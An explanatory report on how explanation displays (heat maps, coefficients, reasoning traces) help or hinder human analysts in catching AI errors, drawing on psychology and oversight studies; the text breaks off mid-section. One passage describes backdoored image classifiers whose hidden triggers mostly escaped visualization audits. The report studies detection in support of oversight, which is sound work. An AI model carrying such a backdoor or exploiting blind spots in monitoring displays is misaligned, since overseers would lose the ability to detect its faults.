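# Presenting model explanations to human analysts so that they can detect and diagnose anomalies

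## The analyst's task and the kinds of explanation

A model explanation accompanies an AI system's output and gives a person some account of how the system arrived at it. It can be a photograph with the decisive regions coloured, a page of written reasoning, documents the system looked up, or a list of named patterns active inside the network. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist using a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, highlights suspect regions and shows a probability score. Such displays are meant to help people catch more of the system's mistakes than they would from the output alone.

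The EU's AI Act makes this kind of checking a design requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to enable human overseers to monitor a system "in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", to interpret its output correctly, and to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The article does not specify what an overseer should see on the screen.

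An *analyst* is a person who reviews a model's outputs or behaviour to find what is wrong with them. An *anomaly* is an output or behaviour that differs from what the model should produce. The *fault* is the cause of the anomaly, and may lie in the model, its training data or its input. The *presentation* is the content, amount, format and timing of what the analyst sees about the model.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer trains a model to read suppliers' invoices and either approve them for payment or hold them for a clerk. The model approves an €18,400 invoice for pump parts. The company paid for that delivery three weeks ago, but the supplier has billed it again under a new invoice number. The approval is an anomaly caused by the training data, in which most of the invoices that clerks held were scans of paper and most of those they approved were digital files. The model learned to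 approve clean digital files, and it gives almost no weight to a field that records whether the company has already paid for the delivery. File type is a *spurious signal* here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

### Detection, diagnosis and two neighbouring tasks

*Detection* is noticing that an anomaly is present, and *diagnosis* is naming or locating the fault behind it. The clerk who remembers paying for those pump parts has detected an anomaly and can stop the payment without knowing why the model went wrong. A developer reading the model's weights might diagnose its dependence on file type before anyone has seen a bad approval. Different people often do the two jobs. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch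 many outputs over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In their scheme, someone overseeing single outputs can flag to the developers any problem they can't fix themselves.

How much a diagnosis must establish depends on where faults can arise. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by source. Some are in the training data, such as wrong labels and spurious signals. Others are in the model, as when a coding error resets part of a trained network to its untrained state. Others arise from the input, when someone gives the model a kind of case that was absent from its training data. An explanation that exposes a spurious signal may not expose a wrong label. The repairs differ too, since retraining on the same data would not fix the invoice model.

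A method can also serve one task and fail at the other. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained image classifiers with known defects and tested whether visualizations of the models' workings would reveal which ones were defective. Some of the models had a backdoor, meaning that a hidden trigger in an image makes the model misclassify it. Integrated Gradients, a method that scores each pixel's contribution to the output, marked only one of the six backdoored models as abnormal. Yet it almost perfectly separated the images on which those models misbehaved from ordinary images. It would have greatly helped an analyst who already suspected a backdoor, but given others little reason to look for one.

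People also use explanations to decide whether to take a model's advice. A doctor deciding how to treat a patient, for example, may treat the model's suggestion as one input. *Over-reliance* is accepting a model's output or advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. The distinction comes from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of automation, which treated misuse and disuse as opposite failures, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Studies of reliance often measure how frequently people agree with the model, but this can be misleading for an analyst's purposes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person using an accurate system can do well by accepting everything, without telling good advice from bad.

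Predicting a model's output is a separate skill, and *simulatability* is how well a person can do it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a test in which people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The paper lists this among simplified tasks, apart from real end tasks such as identifying errors. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) distinguishes three more specific tasks, using a fictional system that recommends things to aliens. Participants had to work out the recommendation themselves, check whether a given recommendation fitted the explanation, or say whether it would change if one observation changed.

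None of these is the same as detecting an anomaly. A clerk who has learned that the model approves clean digital files could confidently predict that it would approve the pump invoice and still not know that the company had already paid. Tests that replace the human predictor with a language model are even further from detection. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes recent work that does this because studies with people are hard to scale.

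### Hits, misses and false alarms

An analyst reviewing cases flags some and passes the rest. Flagging a faulty case is a *hit*, passing a faulty case is a *miss*, and flagging a sound case is a *false alarm*. When the analyst is reviewing the model's own output, a miss is also over-reliance, because the analyst has accepted something wrong, and a false alarm is under-reliance. Under-reliance gets less study, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. In the accounts department, it delays payments to honest suppliers and wastes clerks' time on sound invoices.

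Two analysts can make the same number of mistakes and still need different help. One may have trouble telling faulty cases from sound ones, while the other can tell them apart but needs a lot of evidence before reporting a fault, and so misses faults but raises very few false alarms. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) call the ability to tell the cases apart "sensitivity" and the readiness to report an error "response bias". They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably.

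The way a system presents its output can change how readily people report a finding without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of sixteen words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some worked alone. Some got a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time, with or without an explanation. Others got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those who worked alone. The estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who had only the exploration tools applied roughly the same standard as those who worked alone. A designer who measured only accuracy would have missed these differences.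 However, the participants were lay people doing word puzzles, which is quite different from accounting work, and a "hit" meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read the model itself. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. These weights, its *visible coefficients*, are the same for every case.

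Most current models are too large for that, and a common substitute is *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. The scores appear as a bar chart for tabular data, highlighted words for text, and a heat map for images, with colour over the pixels that contributed most. Some methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Others, such as LIME and SHAP, fit a simple model that imitates the large one around a single case. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reproduces a well-known LIME picture of a husky that a classifier mistook for a wolf, in which the highlighted region is the snow in the background.

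*Concept scores* explain a network's output using concepts that people have words for, rather than pixels. In the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the analyst collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they produce in one layer of the network, which gives a direction in that layer that stands for "striped". The method then checks, for each picture of a zebra, whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The concept score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would. Even random pictures give a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random sets, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent across runs.

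*Influential training examples* are the training cases that most affected the output being explained. They are useful for diagnosing faults in the training data. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cites an experiment in which Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a tenth of the training examples and showed that a method for tracing influence could help find the flipped labels.

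*Retrieved evidence* consists of documents, records or passages relevant to the output, such as the news reports that a fact-checking system shows beside its verdict. Unlike the other kinds of explanation, such as heat maps and concept scores, it is about the world rather than the model. It can therefore help analysts decide whether the output is right, but it doesn't show how the model produced it.

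Language models have added the *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it is itself an output of the model and may not mention what drove the answer. Researchers produce *labelled internal features* by breaking the network's internal activity into recurring patterns and giving each a short description, usually after looking at the inputs that activate it.

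No single invoice model would provide all of these explanations, because coefficients require a simple formula and a reasoning trace requires a language model. If the manufacturer had built its system in each of these ways, with the same fault each time, the analyst would see the following displays.

| Kind of explanation | What the analyst sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Visible coefficients | A large weight on "digital file" and a weight near zero on "already paid" | How the weights came about; the facts of this invoice |
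| Feature attribution | For this invoice, long bars for file type and known supplier, and a stub for "already paid" | Whether other invoices show the same pattern |
| Concept score | A high score for "clean digital page" across all the invoices that the model approves | This invoice; any concept that nobody thought to test |
| Influential training examples | Five old invoices, all rightly approved, all digital files | The feature that makes them influential |
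| Retrieved evidence | A purchase order and a delivery note, both matching the invoice | The earlier payment, unless the search covers the payment ledger; the workings of the model |
| Reasoning trace | A few sentences to the effect that the supplier is known, the order matches and the goods arrived | The file type and the earlier payment |
| Labelled internal features | An active feature with the label "digital document", in a long list of others | Whether that feature changed the decision |

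The coefficients and the bar chart would help most with diagnosis, but they do little to help a clerk decide about this payment unless they print the field's value, "already paid: yes", beside the weight or the bar. An entry from the payment ledger would let the clerk decide in seconds but would leave the fault uncorrected. The sentences in the reasoning trace are all true, but none is relevant to what went wrong.

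### Two ways a presentation fails

An analyst can miss a fault because the explanation contains no sign of it or because the analyst overlooks the sign. An evidence panel with no ledger entry lacks the sign, as does the reasoning trace. The bar chart does show it, but a clerk may miss it by never looking at a short bar at the bottom of the screen.

Experiments with *seeded faults*, which experimenters plant so that they know the right answer, have produced clear cases in which explanations show no sign of the fault. Denain and Steinhardt compared 24 defective image classifiers with 12 normal ones, using five kinds of visualisation and a computed measure of how different two pictures look. All five did well on models whose defect had already lowered their general accuracy. Three of the other models never recognised a particular class, such as backpacks, because the experimenters had removed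 every training image of it. None of the methods marked these models as abnormal, or a model trained on photographs with blurred faces. The comparison involved no human observers, who might see differences that the measure misses, but these results suggest that the problem begins with the explanations, before an analyst looks at them. Adebayo and colleagues similarly found that the heat maps for a mislabelled training image looked much the same whether the model had learned the right label for it or the wrong one.

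Spurious signals were easier to see in the heat maps. The same team trained a classifier on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always stood in front of a bamboo forest, and the heat maps highlighted the background. The team also asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether models that tell dog breeds apart were fit for sale. One of these models relied on a spurious signal from its training data. For each type of heat map, most participants reported that the highlights were not where they expected. Yet their median ratings for this model were 2, 2 and 3, depending on the type of map, against 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and some people still recommended it for sale. Participants rejected a model with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong, and the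 heat maps had little influence on their decision.

An analyst can notice signs of an anomaly and still fail to identify it. Most of these participants saw that something was odd but did not draw the conclusion. Gaube and colleagues give three requirements for successful monitoring: the relevant cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A new layout cannot supply a cue that the explanation lacks, and a more faithful explanation method will not help an analyst who has the cue on screen but cannot interpret it. To find out which problem is present, a designer can introduce a known fault and search the display for signs of it. If the designer finds none despite knowing what the fault is, the content of the display has to change.

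### What the designer chooses

*Content* is the choice of what to show. Broniatowski distinguishes between describing the mechanism behind an output and conveying what the output means for a decision. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the mechanism may be irregular fuel flow, while the meaning for the driver is that the car needs a mechanic. He argues that detailed descriptions of mechanism suit technical people who have to debug a system. By that reasoning, the developer of the invoice model should see the weights and the clerk should see the ledger entry.

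*Amount* is how much of it to show, and avoiding one of the two failures makes the other more likely. A chart of only the five longest bars omits the short bar for "already paid", which is the sign of the fault, while a chart of all forty bars makes it hard to notice. Every addition also raises the *verification cost*, the time and effort an analyst needs to check an output with the material shown. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that bedside decisions leave little time for an explanation, whereas a scientist may spend hours on one.

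*Format* is how the material is presented. The same attribution scores can appear as bars, as colour on a picture of the invoice, or as a sentence. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) propose that highlighting different parts of an explanation leads people to understand the same model differently. They derive this claim from a theory of how people in organisations make sense of surprising events. They offer it to guide design and did not test it in an experiment.

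*Timing* is the point in the review at which each item appears. Drawing on the same theory, Kaur and colleagues propose that explanations do harm when they arrive before people have had a chance to think about the prediction themselves, and that people who already have a plausible explanation are not inclined to look for the accurate one. If they are right, a clerk who first reads in the reasoning trace that the supplier, order and delivery are all fine is less likely to open the payment ledger afterwards.

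## What attention, working memory and reasoning allow

When a sign of a fault is on the screen, an analyst still has to notice it, keep it in mind alongside other facts and draw the right conclusion. Psychologists have measured how people fail at each step, though mostly in tasks where people searched scans, memorised words or guessed rules. Designers of explanation displays often borrow these results, some of which apply to such displays better than others.

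### Inattentional blindness

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often the players in white shirts pass a ball. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, tested whether experts also miss unexpected objects in their own work. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths, and inserted an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 25 people without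 medical training who did the same search also missed the gorilla.

A log showing that an analyst opened a panel, or even looked at the right line, is therefore poor evidence that the analyst noticed what was there. A clerk comparing the amount on the pump invoice with the purchase order could look at the words "already paid: yes" without registering them.

What people are looking for affects what else they notice. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed black shapes around a screen and ignored white ones. They noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed for people who followed the white shapes. Similarly, when 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where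 they had no reason to look for nodules. Hiring people with higher cognitive ability may not help, since it barely predicted who noticed unexpected objects in a meta-analysis of 74 samples. The review suggests adding a second check by people with different expectations or goals.

Surgical displays are closer to model explanations because they add computed information to a picture. In one study, surgeons and trainees steered a small camera through a model cadaver, with or without the outlines of arteries and nerves drawn over the image. The outlines made their steering more accurate, but only 1 of the 15 people who had them noticed either a stray screw or an optic nerve in the wrong place, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the plain picture. In a follow-up, everyone got the same navigation information. The screw was noticed by 8 of the 25 people who had this information on the image and 15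 of the 25 who had it on a second monitor.

A heat map over an invoice could do the same harm, but the surgical evidence is weak. The groups were small, and a person who has spotted one strange object may start looking for others. In another study, surgeons only watched a video of an operation, and overlays made no difference to what they noticed. Fewer people noticed a swab at the edge of the picture when they also had to count the movements of the instruments (3 of 39, against 16 of 34 who just watched). The extra work of using an overlay may do more harm than the overlay itself.

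Analysts also differ from these surgeons in that their job is to look for faults. Strictly speaking, inattentional blindness applies only to kinds of faults that the analyst has not thought of. Analysts miss expected faults for other reasons, such as because faults are rare or the shift is long.

### Satisfaction of search

People who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss a second. Radiology researchers call this *satisfaction of search* and have studied it for over 50 years, according to *From "Satisfaction of Search" to "Subsequent Search Misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

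Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, measured the effect with semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph had three versions, with an easy-to-spot face, a hard-to-spot face or both, so the hard face looked exactly the same whether or not an easy one was present. Sixty people with no radiological experience found 58.3 per cent of the hard faces that appeared alone and 48.1 per cent of those that appeared with an easy one. A small group of 18 radiologists found 68.5 and 50.0 per cent.

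The name comes from the idea that people are satisfied with their first find and stop looking. Earlier studies had cast doubt on this. In one, radiologists missed more abnormalities in chest X-rays when the experimenters added a conspicuous nodule, yet they spent just as long on each image. Researchers suggested instead that a first find may bias people towards looking for similar things, or that thinking about it may use up attention they need to find the next one. In the forest task, though, people did stop early. When lay participants missed a hard face, they had searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Participants who searched longer after a first find also showed a smaller effect, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.32).

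Some reports of satisfaction of search may be statistical artefacts. Researchers commonly measure it only in trials where the participant found the easy target first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that this calculation is biased. It leaves out the trials in which someone found the hard target first, and so removes many of the successes. Their correction gives the success rate to expect if the first find does no harm:

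expected rate = Pq / (Pq + 1 − P)

Here P is the share of hard targets that people find when the target appears alone, and q is the share of trials with both targets found in which people found the easy one first. With this correction, two of Becker and colleagues' data sets no longer showed a significant effect. The effect remained significant in the forest task, where lay participants found 46.2 per cent of the hard faces after an easy one, compared with an expected 55.4 per cent.

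An analyst reading a reasoning trace might similarly find a wrong date and stop before reaching a wrong sum. This may not matter to the clerk, because one error is enough to hold the payment. But a developer who stops after diagnosing one fault may put the model back into use with another still in it. The best remedy depends on the cause. If people stop early, a display could ask them to finish the remaining items. If finding one fault biases them towards similar ones, a list of other kinds of fault would help more. *How did I miss that?* points out that most experiments used two targets of the same type, such as two fractures, so the evidence is weaker for faults of different kinds.

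### Working memory and chunks

*Working memory* holds information while a person is using it. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) summarised evidence that people can remember about seven *chunks*. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. To most readers, 1-9-4-5 is one chunk, because it is a familiar year, while 8-3-0-6 is four. Miller suspected that the recurring seven was only a coincidence. *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (Cowan, 2001) argued that the real limit is three to five chunks.

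The number of items people can hold in working memory depends heavily on the task. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan with pairs of words that participants had learned well enough to treat each pair as a unit. When participants had to recall the words in strict order, they did equally well with four pairs and with eight single words, which suggests a limit of eight words. With more lenient scoring, they did equally well with six pairs and with six single words, which suggests a limit of six chunks. When the experimenters stopped them from silently rehearsing the words, they recalled about three chunks. Researchers also disagree about whether there is a fixed limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a rival view in which people can store any number of items, but store each one less precisely as the number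 grows.

Experts can hold more in working memory because they have more chunks. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* explains that people retrieve familiar material from long-term memory and handle it as a single unit, or chunk. A developer who has seen many attribution charts might take in "relies on file type" at a glance, while a new clerk sees seven separate bars. In Broniatowski's example of a weather forecast, a layperson sees a tiny chance of rain and goes to the beach, but a meteorologist who can read the forecasting model's coefficients recognises an approaching cold front and does something else.

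Some design guidance uses estimates of working memory to decide how many features to show. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, tells developers that a subset of features will not exceed users' working memory, which it says people typically assume to be five to nine features, or four to six chunks. The memory experiments don't justify such a limit for a screen, because their participants had to recall material they could no longer see, whereas an analyst can look again. A single feature may also involve several items, such as a name, a value and a weight. Cowan warned that capacity limits are useful only if researchers can carefully describe the conditions in which they appear.

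### Checking a linear model by hand

Suppose the invoice model is a linear formula and a clerk wants to check its approval score by hand. The table compares a formula with two weights to one with eight. A series of studies on apartment prices used the same two sizes.

| | Two coefficients | Eight coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to read: weights, values and the reported score | 5 | 17 |
| Multiplications | 2 | 8 |
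| Additions | 1 | 7 |
| Comparisons with the reported score | 1 | 1 |
| Most items in mind at once, working down the list | 3 | 3 |
| Products to compare when judging which input mattered most | 2 | 8 |

The larger formula takes four times as many steps, so checking it is slower and gives more chances for a slip. But the clerk never has to remember more than three things at once: the running total, the next weight and the next value. That is within even the low estimates of working memory, so memory limits don't rule out the longer check.

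Comparing all eight products mentally would be harder, since eight is well above Cowan's range. A sorted bar chart would let the clerk compare them by eye. Neither the sum nor the ranking would show whether the pump invoice should be approved, because the arithmetic behind the approval is correct. To find the fault, someone has to compare the weight for "already paid" with what it should be.

Putting the weights on one page and the values on another can add to the clerk's memory load, because the clerk has to remember several weights and which input each belongs to. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by confusing the right word with another from the same list, and rarely gave a word that had not been on it. A clerk who has to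 remember eight weights from another page might likewise recall all of them but apply the one for file type to the supplier. Printing each weight beside its value avoids this.

### Interacting elements and split information

*Cognitive load theory* describes how the demands of a task use up working memory, and education researchers use it to design teaching materials. Its main measure is the number of *interacting elements*, which people must process at the same time because they are logically related, whereas they can process independent elements one by one. According to *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, some of this load comes from the subject itself (*intrinsic load*) and some from how it is presented (*extraneous load*). *An Understandable, Extensible, and Reusable Implementation of the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations Using Modelica* applies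 the same idea to how well people can understand a mathematical model.

On this account, eight weights in a linear formula are fairly easy to check, because the clerk can check each product separately. A formula with three inputs could be harder if it counted "known supplier" only for digital files and only for amounts under €20,000, since the clerk would have to consider all three facts together. The number of features on a screen is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Designers also can't judge the load from the screen alone, because an expert may treat several elements as one.

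Cognitive load theorists also claim that separating related information adds extraneous load, because people have to remember one part while they look for the other. They call this *split attention* and usually advise combining the parts. In the surgical follow-up, however, people with the navigation information on a second monitor steered just as well as those who had it on the image, and they noticed the screw more often. Combining information may therefore help analysts who know what they need to compare, but make them less likely to notice anything else. Much of the research on cognitive load also concerns students learning new material, whereas an analyst can find the error without learning anything lasting about the model.

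### Anchoring, testing and the feeling of understanding

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimates were 25 and 45 per cent respectively. A model's output is a far more credible starting point than a wheel of fortune, so a clerk who first sees "approve, 94 per cent" may start from approval and adjust too little. This should matter more when the clerk has to make a judgement, such as whether a price is plausible, than when the clerk only has to read the answer in the payment ledger.

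People also tend to test a hypothesis only with examples that fit it. In 1960, Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and announce the wrong rule. Only 6 of the 29 participants found the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

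A developer who suspects that the invoice model approves digital files could make the same mistake by looking only at digital files. If the model really approves any page with crisp print, every digital file would fit the developer's theory, and only a crisp paper scan would show that the theory was too narrow. Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that testing where a hypothesis predicts success is often sensible, but that it fails when the true rule is broader than the guess, as it is here. It could help to use a design that Kaur and colleagues suggest, in which the system shows cases with similar inputs but different outputs, along with the features that the model treated as less important.

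A third problem is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after having to write out, step by step, how a device worked, an effect the researchers named the *illusion of explanatory depth*. A fluent reasoning trace could give a clerk the same false confidence. CREST warns that people are very good at making up a story to justify any combination of features, especially if the story fits what they already believed. Asking analysts whether they understand an explanation is therefore a weak test of it. Asking them to write down why the model approved the invoice is better, but only if the explanation is out of sight. Otherwise they can copy from it, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to explain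 the devices from their own knowledge.

### Projection onto heat maps

Heat maps show which parts of an image mattered to a model but not how the model interpreted them, so readers have to infer that. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people do this by projection. They first expect the model to judge as they would, then compare its heat map with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer.

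To test this, the team showed people 89 images, each with a correct and an incorrect label, and asked which label an image classifier had chosen. The classifier was wrong on 59 of the images. One group of 41 people saw the images without heat maps, and another 46 people saw them with heat maps. Separate groups outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label.

Yang and colleagues combined these measurements with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. They took the starting belief from the guesses of people who saw no heat map. In their model, the likelihood of a heat map, given that the classifier chose a particular label, fell exponentially as the map became less similar to the drawings for that label. Suppose that people without a map give "toaster" a 70 per cent chance and "quill" 30 per cent, and that the map is four times as likely if the classifier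 chose "quill" as if it chose "toaster". The updated chance of "quill" is then (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or about 63 per cent.

Without heat maps, people expected the classifier to be right 73 per cent of the time. The maps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points on images the classifier got wrong, and made them slightly worse on images it got right. On 33 of the 89 images, people predicted less accurately with the map than without it. The formula's predictions closely followed people's answers across the images, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and were more accurate than those of a version that ignored the maps.

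If people read heat maps this way, they will tend to suspect a fault when a map highlights different areas from those they would look at themselves, and to miss a fault when it highlights the same areas. A map of the pump invoice that highlighted the supplier's name and the total would reassure a clerk, who would look there too, even if the model was responding to the crispness of the print. Odd highlights could also cause a false alarm about a sound decision.

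The experiment only partly resembles an analyst's work, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants predicted labels for everyday objects they could easily recognise, and the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the images. An analyst who can't identify the right answer may have no clear expectation to compare with the map.

The drawings were also averages across many people, who may explain an image differently. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, tracked the eye movements of 62 people as they wrote explanations of why images deserved their labels. Some looked widely over each image and used more visual words, while others looked at less of it and used words closer in meaning to the label. If analysts also differ in which parts of an invoice they consider important, the same heat map could worry one and reassure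 another. A designer could check whether they differ by asking several clerks to mark the important parts of some invoices before they see the model's heat maps.

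## Choosing how much of the model to show

A linear model requires less guesswork than a heat map, because a designer can print every coefficient beside the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether showing the coefficients helps people correct the model when it is badly wrong. In three of their four experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than people who did not.

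### The apartment experiments

The team recruited 3,800 lay people online and asked them to estimate what flats had sold for, with help from a linear model trained on sales in one New York neighbourhood. It preregistered each experiment, recording its hypotheses before collecting any data.

All participants saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who were given a model also saw the same predicted price, except on one flat where the versions of the model predicted slightly different prices. The experimenters varied only whether the model used two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether its coefficients were visible. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from the presentation.

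In the first experiment, people practised on ten flats and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the sale price themselves. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

On the ten ordinary flats, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions (simulatability). But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, since it was more accurate than they were. People with any version of the model made better estimates than a comparison group without one.

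### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The two-feature model computed every price with this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One of the unusual flats had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula predicts a price of $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the $816,000 it would predict for the same flat with one bathroom. As a result, the prediction for this small flat is close to the $1,580,000 that the model predicts for a two-bedroom, two-bathroom flat of 1,140 square feet.

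The fault is visible in the coefficients, since each bathroom adds $350,000 whatever else the flat contains, and the formula leaves out bedrooms. The eight-feature version has a coefficient for bedrooms, but it still adds the bedroom and bathroom terms separately, so a third bathroom adds as much in a one-bedroom flat as in a five-bedroom one. The researchers used this weakness to design the flat, and note that it would have been harder to find in a model they could not read.

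Participants who saw the coefficients had the same information, but they were thinking about one flat at a time. To use it, they had to notice the odd layout, ask what a third bathroom is worth to someone with one bedroom, and compare their answer with $350,000. The display made it easy to check the sum, which was correct, but didn't help with any of these steps.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | How much people with visible coefficients corrected the price |
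|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less than people without them |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, to match typical US homes | Less than people without them |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction; two-feature model only | Less than people without them |
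| 4, with a warning | 403 | The same, plus a message about the unusual layout | No significant difference |

The researchers invented the three-bathroom flat, so it has no true sale price, and "correcting less" means staying closer to a price that the researchers had good reason to think was too high. The other unusual flat in the first three experiments was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. In experiments 1 and 2, people who saw the coefficients estimated its price less accurately than people who didn't, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price. People with no model estimated this flat's price more accurately than people with one.

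Experiment 4 added another invented flat, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1,140,000. The warning, in red, told people that the flat had an "unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asked them to take this into account. It led people to correct the model's prices for both unusual flats more. For the 726-square-foot flat, the effect of showing the coefficients almost disappeared (p = 0.996). For the 350-square-foot flat, people who saw the coefficients still tended to correct less, though not significantly (p = 0.101), so the warning may have reduced the effect without removing it.

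### Overload or anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is information overload, in which the extra numbers keep people from noticing the odd layout. The other is anchoring. In experiments 1 and 2, people's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's high price fairly accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. People who saw no coefficients apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, which happened to pull their final estimates in the right direction.

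Experiment 4 dropped the guessing step, but among people who got no warning, those who saw the coefficients still corrected less, so anchoring on those guesses can't be the whole cause. Experiment 3 doesn't help separate the possible causes, because making an estimate first could both draw attention to the layout and give people a better anchor. It also cut the practice flats from ten to three and showed people every test flat twice.

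The overload explanation also has a problem, because the two-feature display added only two coefficients, a fixed adjustment and the resulting sums. If the amount of information made people worse at catching mistakes, eight coefficients should have had a much larger effect than two. Yet in experiment 1 the number of features made no significant difference to how far people corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom flat, and after three experiments the researchers saw no strong effect of it on catching mistakes. Distraction may be a better description than overload, since a few numbers can distract people from the facts of a case without exceeding their working memory.

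The warning fits either description, but it is not a clean test because it also included a request that people change how they made their estimate. Someone who had already noticed the three bathrooms might have lowered the price only because of that request. There is weak evidence for another possibility, that people trust a model more when they can see how it works. In experiment 1, confidence in the model's predictions was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale among people who saw the clear two-feature model than among those who saw the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. In experiment 2, the difference was not significant.

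The remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. If coefficients distract people, a designer should move them off the main screen. If a high number anchors people, hiding the coefficients will do little while the model's price is still visible, and it would be better to show the price later.

The results also come from a narrow setting. The participants were lay people, the model was a single linear formula, and the same coefficient distorted its prices for all three unusual flats. A professional valuer might see at once that $350,000 is too much for a third bathroom. The participants were also setting prices, whereas an analyst has to decide whether to flag a case. A participant could notice that a flat was odd and not change the price, or lower the price without knowing why.

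### Longer rules, new terms and more concepts

Other researchers have varied the size of an explanation more directly. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, which used a fictional setting with aliens, presented explanations as rules that each linked some conditions to a recommendation. Its six experiments varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same condition appeared, and how many new concepts the reader had to learn.

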